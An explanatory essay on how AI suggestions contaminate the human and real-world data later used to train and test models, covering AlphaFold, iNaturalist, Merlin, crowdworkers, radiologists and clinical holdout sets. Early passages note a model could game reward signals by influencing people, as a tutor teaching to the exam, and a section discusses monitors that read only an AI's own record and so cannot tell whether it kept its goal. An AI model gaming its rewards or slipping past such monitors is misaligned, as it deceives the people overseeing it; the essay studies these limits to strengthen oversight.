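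Reed describes his own claims as bombastic, and part of his case is a guess about the data that companies have. But if he is right about deployment, the resulting data will be grounded in real outcomes but not independent of the model, much as a bank's repayment records cover only the applicants it approved. A model can also shift several of the signals that Silver and Sutton suggest, such as exam results, likes and profits, by influencing people. A tutor that learns from exam results might teach the exam and neglect the subject.

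Silver and Sutton do leave a role for people. They sketch, but do not test, a system in which a user states a goal such as "improve my fitness" and a neural network turns it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the reward. A small amount of human data would then guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

### Five sources of truth

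The table sorts sources of ground truth by how much of the work people must still do. Many real datasets combine several of them.

| Source of truth | What people must still do | What machines can do | How circularity could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Choose the problem and confirm that the formal statement means what they intended | Search for proofs and check every step | A model translates the problem into formal language, and later models learn from its mistranslation |
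| Physical measurement | Decide what to measure, and make sure that the sample and the instrument are sound | Take readings and run routine experiments | A model's prediction fills gaps in the readings or guides their interpretation |
| Delayed outcomes, such as survival or loan repayment | Choose the outcome that matters and decide how long to wait for it | Collect and link the records | People act on a prediction and change the outcome |
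| Expert judgement | Study the case and reach a view | Prepare cases and find disagreements between experts | Experts see a model's answer first, or a model that imitates them takes their place |
| People's own preferences and language | Choose, speak and write for themselves | Record the choices and predict the easy ones | People pick up a chatbot's tastes and phrases, or its guesses replace their answers |

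### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts that shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) points out that AlphaFold drew on knowledge of protein structures that scientists had built up over a century, so its success is not simply a case of AI replacing laboratory work.

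Much of that knowledge is in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. It held about 170,000 when DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous in 2020. Biologists had determined the structures by experiment, for instance by growing a crystal of the protein and recording how it scatters X-rays, and a single structure could take years. The measurements came from instruments, but people chose the proteins, prepared the samples and worked out which arrangement of atoms fitted the readings.

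AlphaFold 2 also learned from its own predictions. Its developers, John Jumper and colleagues, reported in Nature in 2021 that they first trained a network on experimental structures and used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences. They then trained a new network on a mixture of the experimental structures and the highest-confidence predictions. Predictions made up about three-quarters of the mixture, and the new network was more accurate than one trained on experimental structures alone.

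The developers could rely on this improvement because they had independent structures to test against. CASP, a competition held every two years, provides such a test. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet published, or are about to solve. Teams receive only the sequences, and assessors compare their predictions with the experimental results. AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020.

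The Protein Data Bank keeps predicted structures separate from experimental ones. Since October 2006 it has accepted only structures that rest substantially on measurements of a physical specimen. Predictions go to other collections, such as the AlphaFold database, which has more than 200 million of them. Since 2022 the archive's main American website has shown both kinds of structure, but it marks the predictions with a different symbol and lets users leave them out of searches. Biologists who deposit an X-ray structure in the archive must include the underlying measurements, so that others can check the structure against them.

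This separation is incomplete because predictions now influence the experiments. An X-ray detector records how bright each spot of scattered light is, but not the phase of the waves, which is how their peaks line up. Crystallographers need both to calculate a map of the protein. They often borrow approximate phases from a similar structure, now frequently an AlphaFold prediction. The first map then tends to resemble the prediction, even where the real protein differs. Under a strict definition, the finished structure is circular because AlphaFold's prediction helped produce it.

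Crystallographers call this problem model bias, and they had ways of detecting it long before AlphaFold. They set aside roughly 5% to 10% of the measured spots, never use them to adjust the structure, and test how well the finished structure predicts them. They can also delete a doubtful part of the structure and check whether the measurements restore it. These tests work because the brightness of the spots does not depend on any prediction. They can still miss small local errors, so the archive's file format has a place to record the starting model and whether it was computed. Developers can later use that record to keep structures that started from a computed model out of a test set.

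Measurement still corrects AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure. In a 2023 Nature Methods paper, Terwilliger and colleagues compared these predictions with experimental crystallographic maps. Many matched closely, but even some very high-confidence predictions had parts of the protein at the wrong angle or in the wrong local shape. The researchers recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses.

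### Judging research before anyone has done it

No instrument can measure whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. This question matters especially for AI safety because developers hope to automate part of that research, and much of it concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which proposals experienced researchers prefer.

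Claude Opus 4.6 was given human-written proposals, worked out questions that might have motivated them, and then wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after discussion.

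Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

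The models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Guessing on all 92 pairs would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts. All the other models scored within that range, and even the best result is hard to distinguish from luck.

Part of the models' difficulty came from how the test presented the proposals. Swapping the order of the two proposals in a pair changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that answered the motivating question well, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

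A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources. By this reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, and it limits what the 77% can mean, because the study measures agreement with quick expert opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones led to useful results. A model could disagree with the researchers and be right, but there is no evidence that this happened.

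Models do much better at research when experiments can settle the question. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) cites analyses in which AI is already better than human experts at directing its own research, and this ability has been doubling every three months since the end of 2025.

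Other fields show a similar gap between choosing a question and working on it. Hall and Myers tested the newest models against a leading political scientist's published work and found that the models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers published later. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. These ratings suggest the models had weaker ideas, though expected success is itself an expert opinion, and experts may undervalue unfamiliar work.

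A developer could settle some of these questions by funding both proposals in a pair and comparing the results. Those results would replace expert judgement as the ground truth, but they would take longer to get and cost much more. Until someone does this, expert opinion is the best available ground truth for such choices, and its low reliability is a reason to collect several opinions on each case.

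Preferences are different because the fact to be recorded is what a person likes or wants. An expert can be wrong about whether a proposal will work, but if someone dislikes a cake, no better measurement will show that they liked it. People can misreport what they want or change their minds, so their answers are imperfect records. Prolific, a company that sells access to human participants, tried to predict which of two AI responses people would choose, and its accuracy stalled at 66%. Most of its errors came from close calls, where the choice depended on details such as whether an answer fitted the person's own situation. Prolific has a commercial interest in this finding. A better model might beat 66%, but developers would still need people's actual choices to know whether it had.

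### Does an AI system always need a human anchor?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, make a more general argument for outside information. They consider a monitor that checks whether an AI system is still pursuing its assigned goal by reading only the system's internal record, which contains every input, output and log available to the system. Suppose two situations leave the same record, but the system has kept to its goal in only one of them. The monitor must give the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one. Adding more monitors that read the same record would not help.

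An AI agent might be told to update a particular online service, which it reaches through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service that gives identical responses, the agent's record won't show the mistake. A made-up reference in a scientific paper can also look exactly like a real one, so a reader can detect it only by looking for the cited work. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 referred to a work that does not exist.

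Likewise, no detector that reads only the database entry for the walker's beetle can determine whether the walker recognised the species or accepted the app's suggestion, so the database also needs to record the entry's provenance, meaning how it came about.

The proof is correct and short, so the argument depends mostly on whether such pairs exist, which Li and colleagues say must be shown separately for each use of AI. No such pair exists when the record contains everything needed for the verdict, as when a computer checks a formal proof against a fixed statement, so nobody has to supply more evidence during the work. The theorem also applies only to monitors that must never be wrong. A monitor that is right 99% of the time may be good enough, although its developers need outside evidence to find out how often it is right.

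The proof does not require the outside information to come from a person. A search of a library catalogue can expose a false reference, and a secure identity check can show which service the alias reaches. Li and colleagues also state that added information is enough when no two possible cases share both the record and the added information but require different verdicts. Either a sensor or a person can supply information that meets this condition.

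A second theorem in the paper uses Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop (the halting problem) to show that no general procedure can decide for every possible system whether it will keep its goal forever. This doesn't establish a need for people either. A person who could always give the right answer would have to do something that no computer can, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that claiming people can do this would need a separate argument.

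Li and colleagues base their conclusion about human judgement on another premise. They limit their discussion to AI systems that serve human purposes, and define a system's goal as the standard that an authorised person or institution has set. It follows almost by definition that people must set and revise the goal. Many readers will accept the premise, but it is a claim about who ought to be in charge, which no theorem about records could prove. The paper treats the question of who may revise a goal as normative and separate from the proof. Silver and Sutton's proposal is compatible with the premise, since the user still chooses the goal and says whether the result is satisfactory.

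Someone with the right to set a goal may still be poor at checking whether a system has met it. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

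## How can human observation stay independent of AI suggestions?

A person's observation stays independent of a model only if someone collects the person's answer before the model's suggestion appears and stores it separately. Otherwise, the model's suggestions can feed back into its training data, as in wildlife recording, where apps suggest names for volunteers' observations and are then trained on those observations.

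### From a suggestion to a training label

iNaturalist is a website and app where people post photographs of wild plants, animals and fungi and identify each other's finds. Suppose the walker from the earlier example uploads the beetle there and accepts the top name on the computer vision model's list of likely species. A second user sees the photograph with that name already beside it and clicks "agree". Two matching identifications can make a record "Research Grade", iNaturalist's label for records that scientists may want to use. The photograph can then help to train the next version of the model. The record carries two people's names, but it may not contain any judgement that either of them made without the model.

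According to iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, the training collection grows by over a million photographs and over a thousand taxa (species or other biological groups) every month. iNaturalist trains a new model each month, using at most 1,000 photographs of any one species. Users have posted more than 400,000 observations of the western honey bee, so a few wrong names do little harm. But if a rare species has only 50 photographs and five show something else, a tenth of the model's training photographs for that species are mislabeled.

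To test a new version, iNaturalist's staff take 1,000 random Research Grade records from each major group of organisms or region, leaving out any that the model trained on. They count the model as correct if it agrees with the community's identification. This method can overstate the model's accuracy. If an earlier version suggested a wrong name and two people accepted it, a new version that repeats the mistake is counted as correct. Research Grade records are also easier to identify than average, because people have agreed on them.

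The model can get undeserved credit only on records where the community's name is wrong, so if 5% of the names are wrong, the test overstates the model's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. For this limit to be useful, someone has to find out how many names are wrong.

### Auditing a random sample

iNaturalist (2024) tried to find out by drawing 10,000 records at random and asking experienced users to check them. More than 2,750 people took part, and they found that 95% of the Research Grade records were correct. An earlier iNaturalist audit of 1,000 records had put the figure at 97%, and at 79% for records that still needed identification.

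By these figures, shared mistakes can inflate the model's average score on Research Grade records by about 5 points at most. The inflation could be much larger for some groups. Only 81% of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 91%, so a model's score on them could be about 19 points too high. For rare African insects, the first two audits together covered five records, and the interval was 15% to 95%.

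The audits were not blind, as iNaturalist acknowledges, because the people checking a record could see its existing name and each other's answers. Its staff argue that this doesn't affect the accuracy estimate as long as the checkers are qualified. But trials with radiologists, described below, show that an answer on the screen can sway qualified people.

The qualification was also easy to get. Checkers needed at least three "improving" identifications of the species or group on the same continent, meaning ones that made a record's name more precise and that other users then supported. Identifications of a user's own finds counted. In one case, the model's suggestions had in effect helped to qualify a person to check its labels. The participant, who was asked to check a record of the genus *Diplotaxis*, wrote that they had only ever identified it in three finds of their own, by accepting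 suggestions they could not verify.

In a stricter audit, experts would see the photograph, the place and the date, but no names until they had answered. They would qualify through a test or through work they had done without the app. The main constraint is people's time. If about 95% of a group's records are correct, checking 100 of them gives an estimate within roughly 4 percentage points. Checking 100 records for each of the thousand or so taxa that join iNaturalist's model every month would take 100,000 checks a month, ten times the size of the 2024 sample. Volunteers are also hard to match with records, and several complained about being sent species from places they did not know. Such audits are therefore realistic for large groups and a few chosen small ones, but not for every species.

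### Merlin and eBird

In 2021, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology launched Merlin Sound ID, a phone app that identifies birds from their song in real time. The lab also runs eBird, where birdwatchers submit lists of the birds they have found and volunteers review unusual reports. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* explains that staff encourage people who report a bird based on Merlin's identification to upload the recording too, and that these recordings help train later versions of Merlin.

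Tim Carney, who reviews bird reports from several counties in Maryland, used to ask for more evidence on up to 50 uncommon birds in a typical migration season. He says the number has grown dramatically because people rely on Merlin. One of these species is the Philadelphia vireo, whose song closely resembles that of the much more common red-eyed vireo. The songs differ in their rhythm over time, but Merlin analyses sound in three-second pieces.

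Merlin's project manager, Drew Weber, replies that birdwatchers have probably overlooked Philadelphia vireos in the past and that Merlin is helping to correct this. He makes the same argument about high-pitched species, such as the blackpoll warbler, that people with hearing loss easily miss. His argument is plausible, so a rise in reports alone doesn't show whether the records are getting better or worse. An expert could check a sample of reports by listening to the recordings without seeing Merlin's answer.

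The sample has to be random. eBird's reviewers concentrate on unusual reports, so they may catch the error when Merlin misidentifies a common bird as a rare one. But if Merlin misidentifies a Philadelphia vireo as a red-eyed vireo, the report looks ordinary and probably nobody checks it.

In *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys*, Goodman describes 144 paired counts that she and staff at the Schoodic Institute carried out in 2023. In each count, human surveyors and the Merlin app recorded the birds at the same spot. The people made 382 detections and Merlin made 222. The people were correct in 92% of their individual identifications and Merlin in 86%. Merlin also reported 12 species that were not there. When two devices ran the app at the same time, they produced different species lists in 57% of the counts.

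The surveyors found eight species that Merlin never identified correctly, and Merlin correctly identified four that they missed. If the surveyors had only confirmed what Merlin reported, they would have missed those eight. Goodman therefore proposes using Merlin as a second observer, with a person as the first. For the person's list to stay independent, they would have to finish it before looking at the phone. These results apply to the 2023 version of the app. A better version would change the numbers, but the person would still need to finish their list first.

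### Keeping the original photograph or recording

An expert who checks a record blind can still be wrong if AI editing has changed how the bird looks in the photograph. The ecologist Alexander Lees and colleagues warned of this in a 2026 commentary in Nature Ecology & Evolution. Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* describes their main example, a report of a red-winged blackbird in central Brazil, far outside its North American range. The bird was an epaulet oriole, a common South American species. The photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and the tool had added features of the blackbird.

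Lees and colleagues produced the same change themselves by giving Google's Gemini 3 a photograph of an epaulet oriole and the instruction "make this look better". They expect the edited image to fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers. If it does, later identifications would all agree on the same wrong answer.

Such images still seem to be rare. The Next Web reports that the researchers who wrote the commentary have found several hundred suspect images in three large collections. Users have flagged about 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images for AI use, or roughly one in 436,000. These figures cover only the images people have noticed, and convincing alterations matter most. A single false photograph can change a distribution map if it shows a bird thousands of kilometres from its range.

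eBird now prohibits AI-generated images and AI "enhancement" of photographs, and accepts blurred or low-resolution originals. For sound recordings it rules out noise reduction of any kind, because this can remove details that identify the species. Curators mark real photographs with too much editing as "Over-edited" and hide images that are largely artificial from the public.

The rule requires photographers to give up some attractive pictures, takes up some of curators' time, and depends heavily on honesty. In one of eBird's examples, an AI tool removed food from a grasshopper sparrow's bill and added a dark facial stripe that the species does not have. eBird says curators could find such a change very hard to detect. Technical records of a file's origin may help, but a contributor who keeps the original file can already settle most doubts.

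### Do paid labellers use AI?

AI companies and researchers also buy human judgements from online workers. If the workers paste the task into a chatbot, the buyer gets model output instead. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the best-known early estimate of how often this happens, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023, they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They then trained a classifier on summaries people had written before ChatGPT and summaries ChatGPT had written. It labelled 33% to 46% of the workers' summaries as AI-assisted, depending on the threshold used.

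This figure is now history, and it was always narrow. It came from 46 summaries of the kind that a chatbot writes easily and a person finds tedious. Later measurements vary widely:

| Measurement | Platform and task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries of medical abstracts | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific, the same task | about a third |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific, five-minute survey about drones | 8% |
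| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk, the same survey | 83.7% |
| December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific, all kinds of studies | 1% |

The two 2025 figures come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Xu and Malkin counted a response as suspicious if the person had copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, had pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. Each group had about 50 people, so 8% means four people. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, although some Mechanical Turk workers may have clicked "yes" to the AI question without reading it.

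The 1% figure is based on much better evidence. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used chat histories and Prolific records donated by 408 weekly ChatGPT users, matching the two by time across 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, only 1% of the submissions involved it, and that share did not rise over more than three years. The true rate of AI use among them may be higher, because most also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not have.

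These findings are compatible, because a worker may use a chatbot to summarise a dense abstract but not to say which of two pictures they prefer. A developer who buys written explanations should therefore expect more AI use than average, and should measure it on that task.

Sehgal and colleagues also found that 5% of the workers (21 people) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%. Tracking workers across many studies is therefore worthwhile, but workers who use AI currently face little risk. The researchers could see both the AI use and a payment decision for 60 submissions whose instructions prohibited AI, and all 60 were paid. Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions contained ratings, choices or short exact answers.

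Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested this with 720 workers on Prolific who were summarizing abstracts. Asking them directly and showing the abstract as an image to prevent copying reduced estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. However, even among summaries that seemed to be human-written, those from workers who had received the request kept fewer of the important keywords. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected use on Prolific fell from 8% to zero with a similar request, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

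Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Blocking also removes the best evidence of AI use, the pasting itself. Xu and Malkin recommend letting people copy and paste and recording when they do.

How buyers handle answers they suspect are AI-written also matters. In the survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from online workers said they had seen AI-written responses. Six of the 44 had kept those responses in their data and treated them like any others.

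### Does it matter who answers first?

In a blind first reading, a person records a judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion. Radiologists call this "second-reader" AI, and *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* notes that many approved products work this way. These products are meant to catch what the radiologist missed. The first reading becomes independent data only if the software saves it before the AI's result appears.

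Seeing a wrong AI suggestion first can make even very experienced radiologists less accurate, according to an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they looked. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

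These drops reflect both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoids this problem because nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. For very experienced readers, the rate stayed at 63.3%. Expertise seems to offer some protection, but the mammography results suggest that developers should not count on it.

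Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of AI suggestions affects radiologists' answers. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's answers from the start, and the other saw them only after giving provisional answers. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers afterwards. They took no longer than the other group, but they found the AI less useful. For critical or life-threatening findings, the timing made little difference.

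People who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion can make slightly worse final decisions when the AI is good. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, describes a trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic cases. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the two AI-assisted groups was not statistically significant overall, but the group that saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

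A hospital can limit this drop in the score by using blind first readings for only some of its cases. If blind first readings lower the score by 3 points and the hospital uses them for one case in ten, the average score falls by 0.3 points. The hospital learns from those cases how its doctors judge without the AI, and how often each of them is right.

### A procedure for recording both answers

The strongest objection to these safeguards is that AI suggestions correct human mistakes. Merlin hears birds that people miss, and the clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did better with AI in either order. Sharpe, Hill and colleagues, in *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data*, report a benefit for volunteers who identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Nobody needs to give up this help to obtain independent data, provided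 that the system stores the person's first answer as well as the final one. A species app, a hospital or a labelling company could do so as follows:

1. Save the photograph, scan or sound recording as the device produced it.
2. In a randomly chosen share of cases, ask the person for an answer before showing any suggestion, and accept "I don't know".
3. Save that answer so that nobody can overwrite it. Then show the suggestion, and save the final answer separately with the reason for any change.
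4. In every case, log which version of the model ran, what it suggested, whether the person saw it, and whether they saw anyone else's answer.
5. Send a random sample of the original files to experts who see no earlier answers, and save each expert's answer.

The random choice in the second step matters because people tend to ask for help with difficult cases. If a developer compared cases where users asked for a suggestion with cases where they didn't, the difference would reflect the difficulty of the cases as well as the model's influence.

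When someone changes a judgment after seeing an AI's result, the reason matters because the change may add a human observation or only copy the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's result. Some changed their rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

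Logging is the easiest safeguard to add, but logs are easy to misread. iNaturalist marks identifications that users have picked from the model's list. Several experienced users say they often pick a name they already had in mind because choosing it from the list saves typing, so the mark overstates the model's influence on them. It understates the influence on a second user who agrees with a name that came from the model. The log should therefore record what each person saw as well as what they clicked, though it still won't show whether someone consulted a chatbot on another device.

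Blind first readings may also reduce participation. Many people open a species app because they don't know what they have found, and requiring a guess could drive them away. If they can answer "I don't know", most of the usable first readings will come from experienced people. These people tend to know common species and their own region best, so expert audits have to cover less common species and other regions.

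The last step keeps every expert's answer because a majority vote discards information. For *Who Goes First?*, 10 to 13 radiologists had labelled each X-ray independently, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them reported it. A finding that six of 12 radiologists saw therefore got the same label as one that all 12 saw. A model trained on such labels cannot learn which cases are doubtful, and a test that uses them can mark an answer wrong even when nearly half of the experts gave it.

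Disagreement can also expose a badly written question. *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 12 members of teams that develop medical AI. One team discovered that half of its experts had understood a question differently from the other half, which made at least half of the dataset useless. After that, the team tested its instructions on a small scale first. In another project, a single image of a retina received all four possible ratings of glaucoma risk.

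Keeping several answers takes almost no storage, but collecting them is expensive. The 40 X-rays alone required at least 400 expert readings. AI suggestions make collecting several answers look unnecessary because they lead annotators to agree more often. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five annotators chose GPT-4's labels 8% of the time when they worked unaided, and 38% of the time when the screen had already highlighted those labels. A developer who took agreement as a sign of quality would have preferred the labels that GPT-4 had influenced.

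## How can outcomes be measured once a model guides decisions?

In a blind first reading, software saves a doctor's opinion before the AI's suggestion appears. This method doesn't work for outcomes, because whether a patient has a heart attack depends partly on what the doctor did after seeing a risk score. To find out what would have happened without the score, a health service must either care for some patients without it or estimate the answer from its records, which requires strong assumptions.

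### How a successful score spoils its own data

QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and a doctor may prescribe statins if the score is high. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) explains that if developers retrain such a score on recent records, it will underestimate the risk of the people it helped. A risk factor that doctors have treated successfully looks harmless in those records, so the retrained score gives it no weight, and patients with that factor lose the extra treatment that kept them well.

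*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure holds, the warning counts as a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate when treatment works better. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might abandon a model that is helping its patients. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest also measuring how often clinicians act on the warnings, because a drop in accuracy may be a good sign if they usually do.

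Real records can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) examined how LACE+, a score that predicts hospital readmission within 30 days of discharge, performed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. In the last year, readmissions may have started to fall relative to the predictions. Either the hospital's care had improved or the score had become less accurate, and the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions isn't enough to tell which. Davis and colleagues warn that retraining on the results of a successful tool may end up "updating away useful signals", and list this among the problems for which hospitals still lack an agreed method.

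### Predictions that make themselves come true

Feedback can also make a bad prediction look right. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. ECMO is scarce and has serious complications, so a hospital decides not to offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on older records gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do similar patients. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted chance falls to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save such patients, but the hospital would have no record of it working for them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same danger when a prediction of death leads doctors to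 withdraw life-saving treatment.

Checking the model's accuracy after its introduction does not reveal this kind of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes another hypothetical case. A medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict who will live another six months. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the centre continues to treat them and stops treating those with fast-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

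The model's accuracy can rise as a result. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and that with radiotherapy 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without radiotherapy, only 25% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this hypothetical example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.68 when patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy, because the difference in survival between the groups grows.

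Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed patients' outcomes. Good calibration means, for example, that 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. If this is true both before and after doctors start seeing the score, the score hasn't prevented any illness in that group. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one, but the examples show that a hospital cannot judge a score by its accuracy alone.

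### The holdout set

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose to keep some patients' outcomes independent of the score. The procedure has four steps:

1. Shortly before an update, choose a group of patients at random.
2. Calculate no score for them. Their doctors rely on their own judgement and can use every treatment they would normally use.
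3. Record what happens to these patients.
4. Train the next version of the score on their records alone, and use it for patients outside the next holdout set.

The held-out patients still receive ordinary care, so the new version estimates the risk under ordinary care without a score. Doctors need this estimate to decide whether a patient should have more than ordinary care. Patients who had a score but went untreated cannot substitute for the held-out patients, because their doctors had seen the score and may have had good reasons not to treat them.

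The next version of the model learns only from data on held-out patients, so its fresh share is 100% even if the health service holds out one patient in a hundred. Hardt's equations predict slow correction for a fresh share of 1%, so that prediction doesn't apply here.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare this method with leaving the score unchanged and with naive updating, which means retraining on patients whose doctors saw the score. They assume that:

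- the true risks change enough to matter, but gradually;
- the score's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n when it learns from n patients;
- the harm to a patient with a score is proportional to that squared error, and the harm to a patient without one is a fixed amount;
- patients arrive independently, at a steady rate of N per year (or other unit of time).

Under these assumptions, the total harm from either alternative grows at least in proportion to N. With a holdout set, it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), in which case having eight times as many patients leads to only four times the total harm.

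The exponent comes from balancing three sources of harm. Suppose a health service updates the score u times a year and withholds it from n patients each time, or n × u patients a year. The other patients, nearly N of them, suffer a total harm of about N/n because the score was fitted to a limited sample, and about N/u because the world has changed since the last update. If n and u are both N^(1/3), the harm from each source, including withholding the score, is about N^(2/3), apart from constant factors.

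For a million patients a year, this would mean 100 updates a year with 100 held-out patients each. Few health services could update a score twice a week, and the outcomes for a score that predicts one-year risk take a year to arrive. If the time between updates is fixed, the harm grows in proportion to N even with a holdout set, because the score goes out of date between updates. Even then, for large N, the harm with a holdout set approaches that of an ideal method that could observe ordinary care without withholding the score from anyone, while the harm from naive updating or no updating stays higher.

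Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that no other method can generally match holding some people out of scoring, because records made while a score is in use are ambiguous. If 10% of a group fall ill under the score, their risk without it might be 40%, with treatment preventing three-quarters of cases, or 12%, with treatment preventing a sixth. Detailed records of who received which treatment, and why, could sometimes show which is true. The argument also assumes that the true risks change. If they stay the same, a good score needs no updating, and there is no reason to hold anyone out.

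### How many patients to hold out

A larger holdout set produces a better score but leaves more patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost of one round as

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here N is the total number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was trained on n held-out patients.

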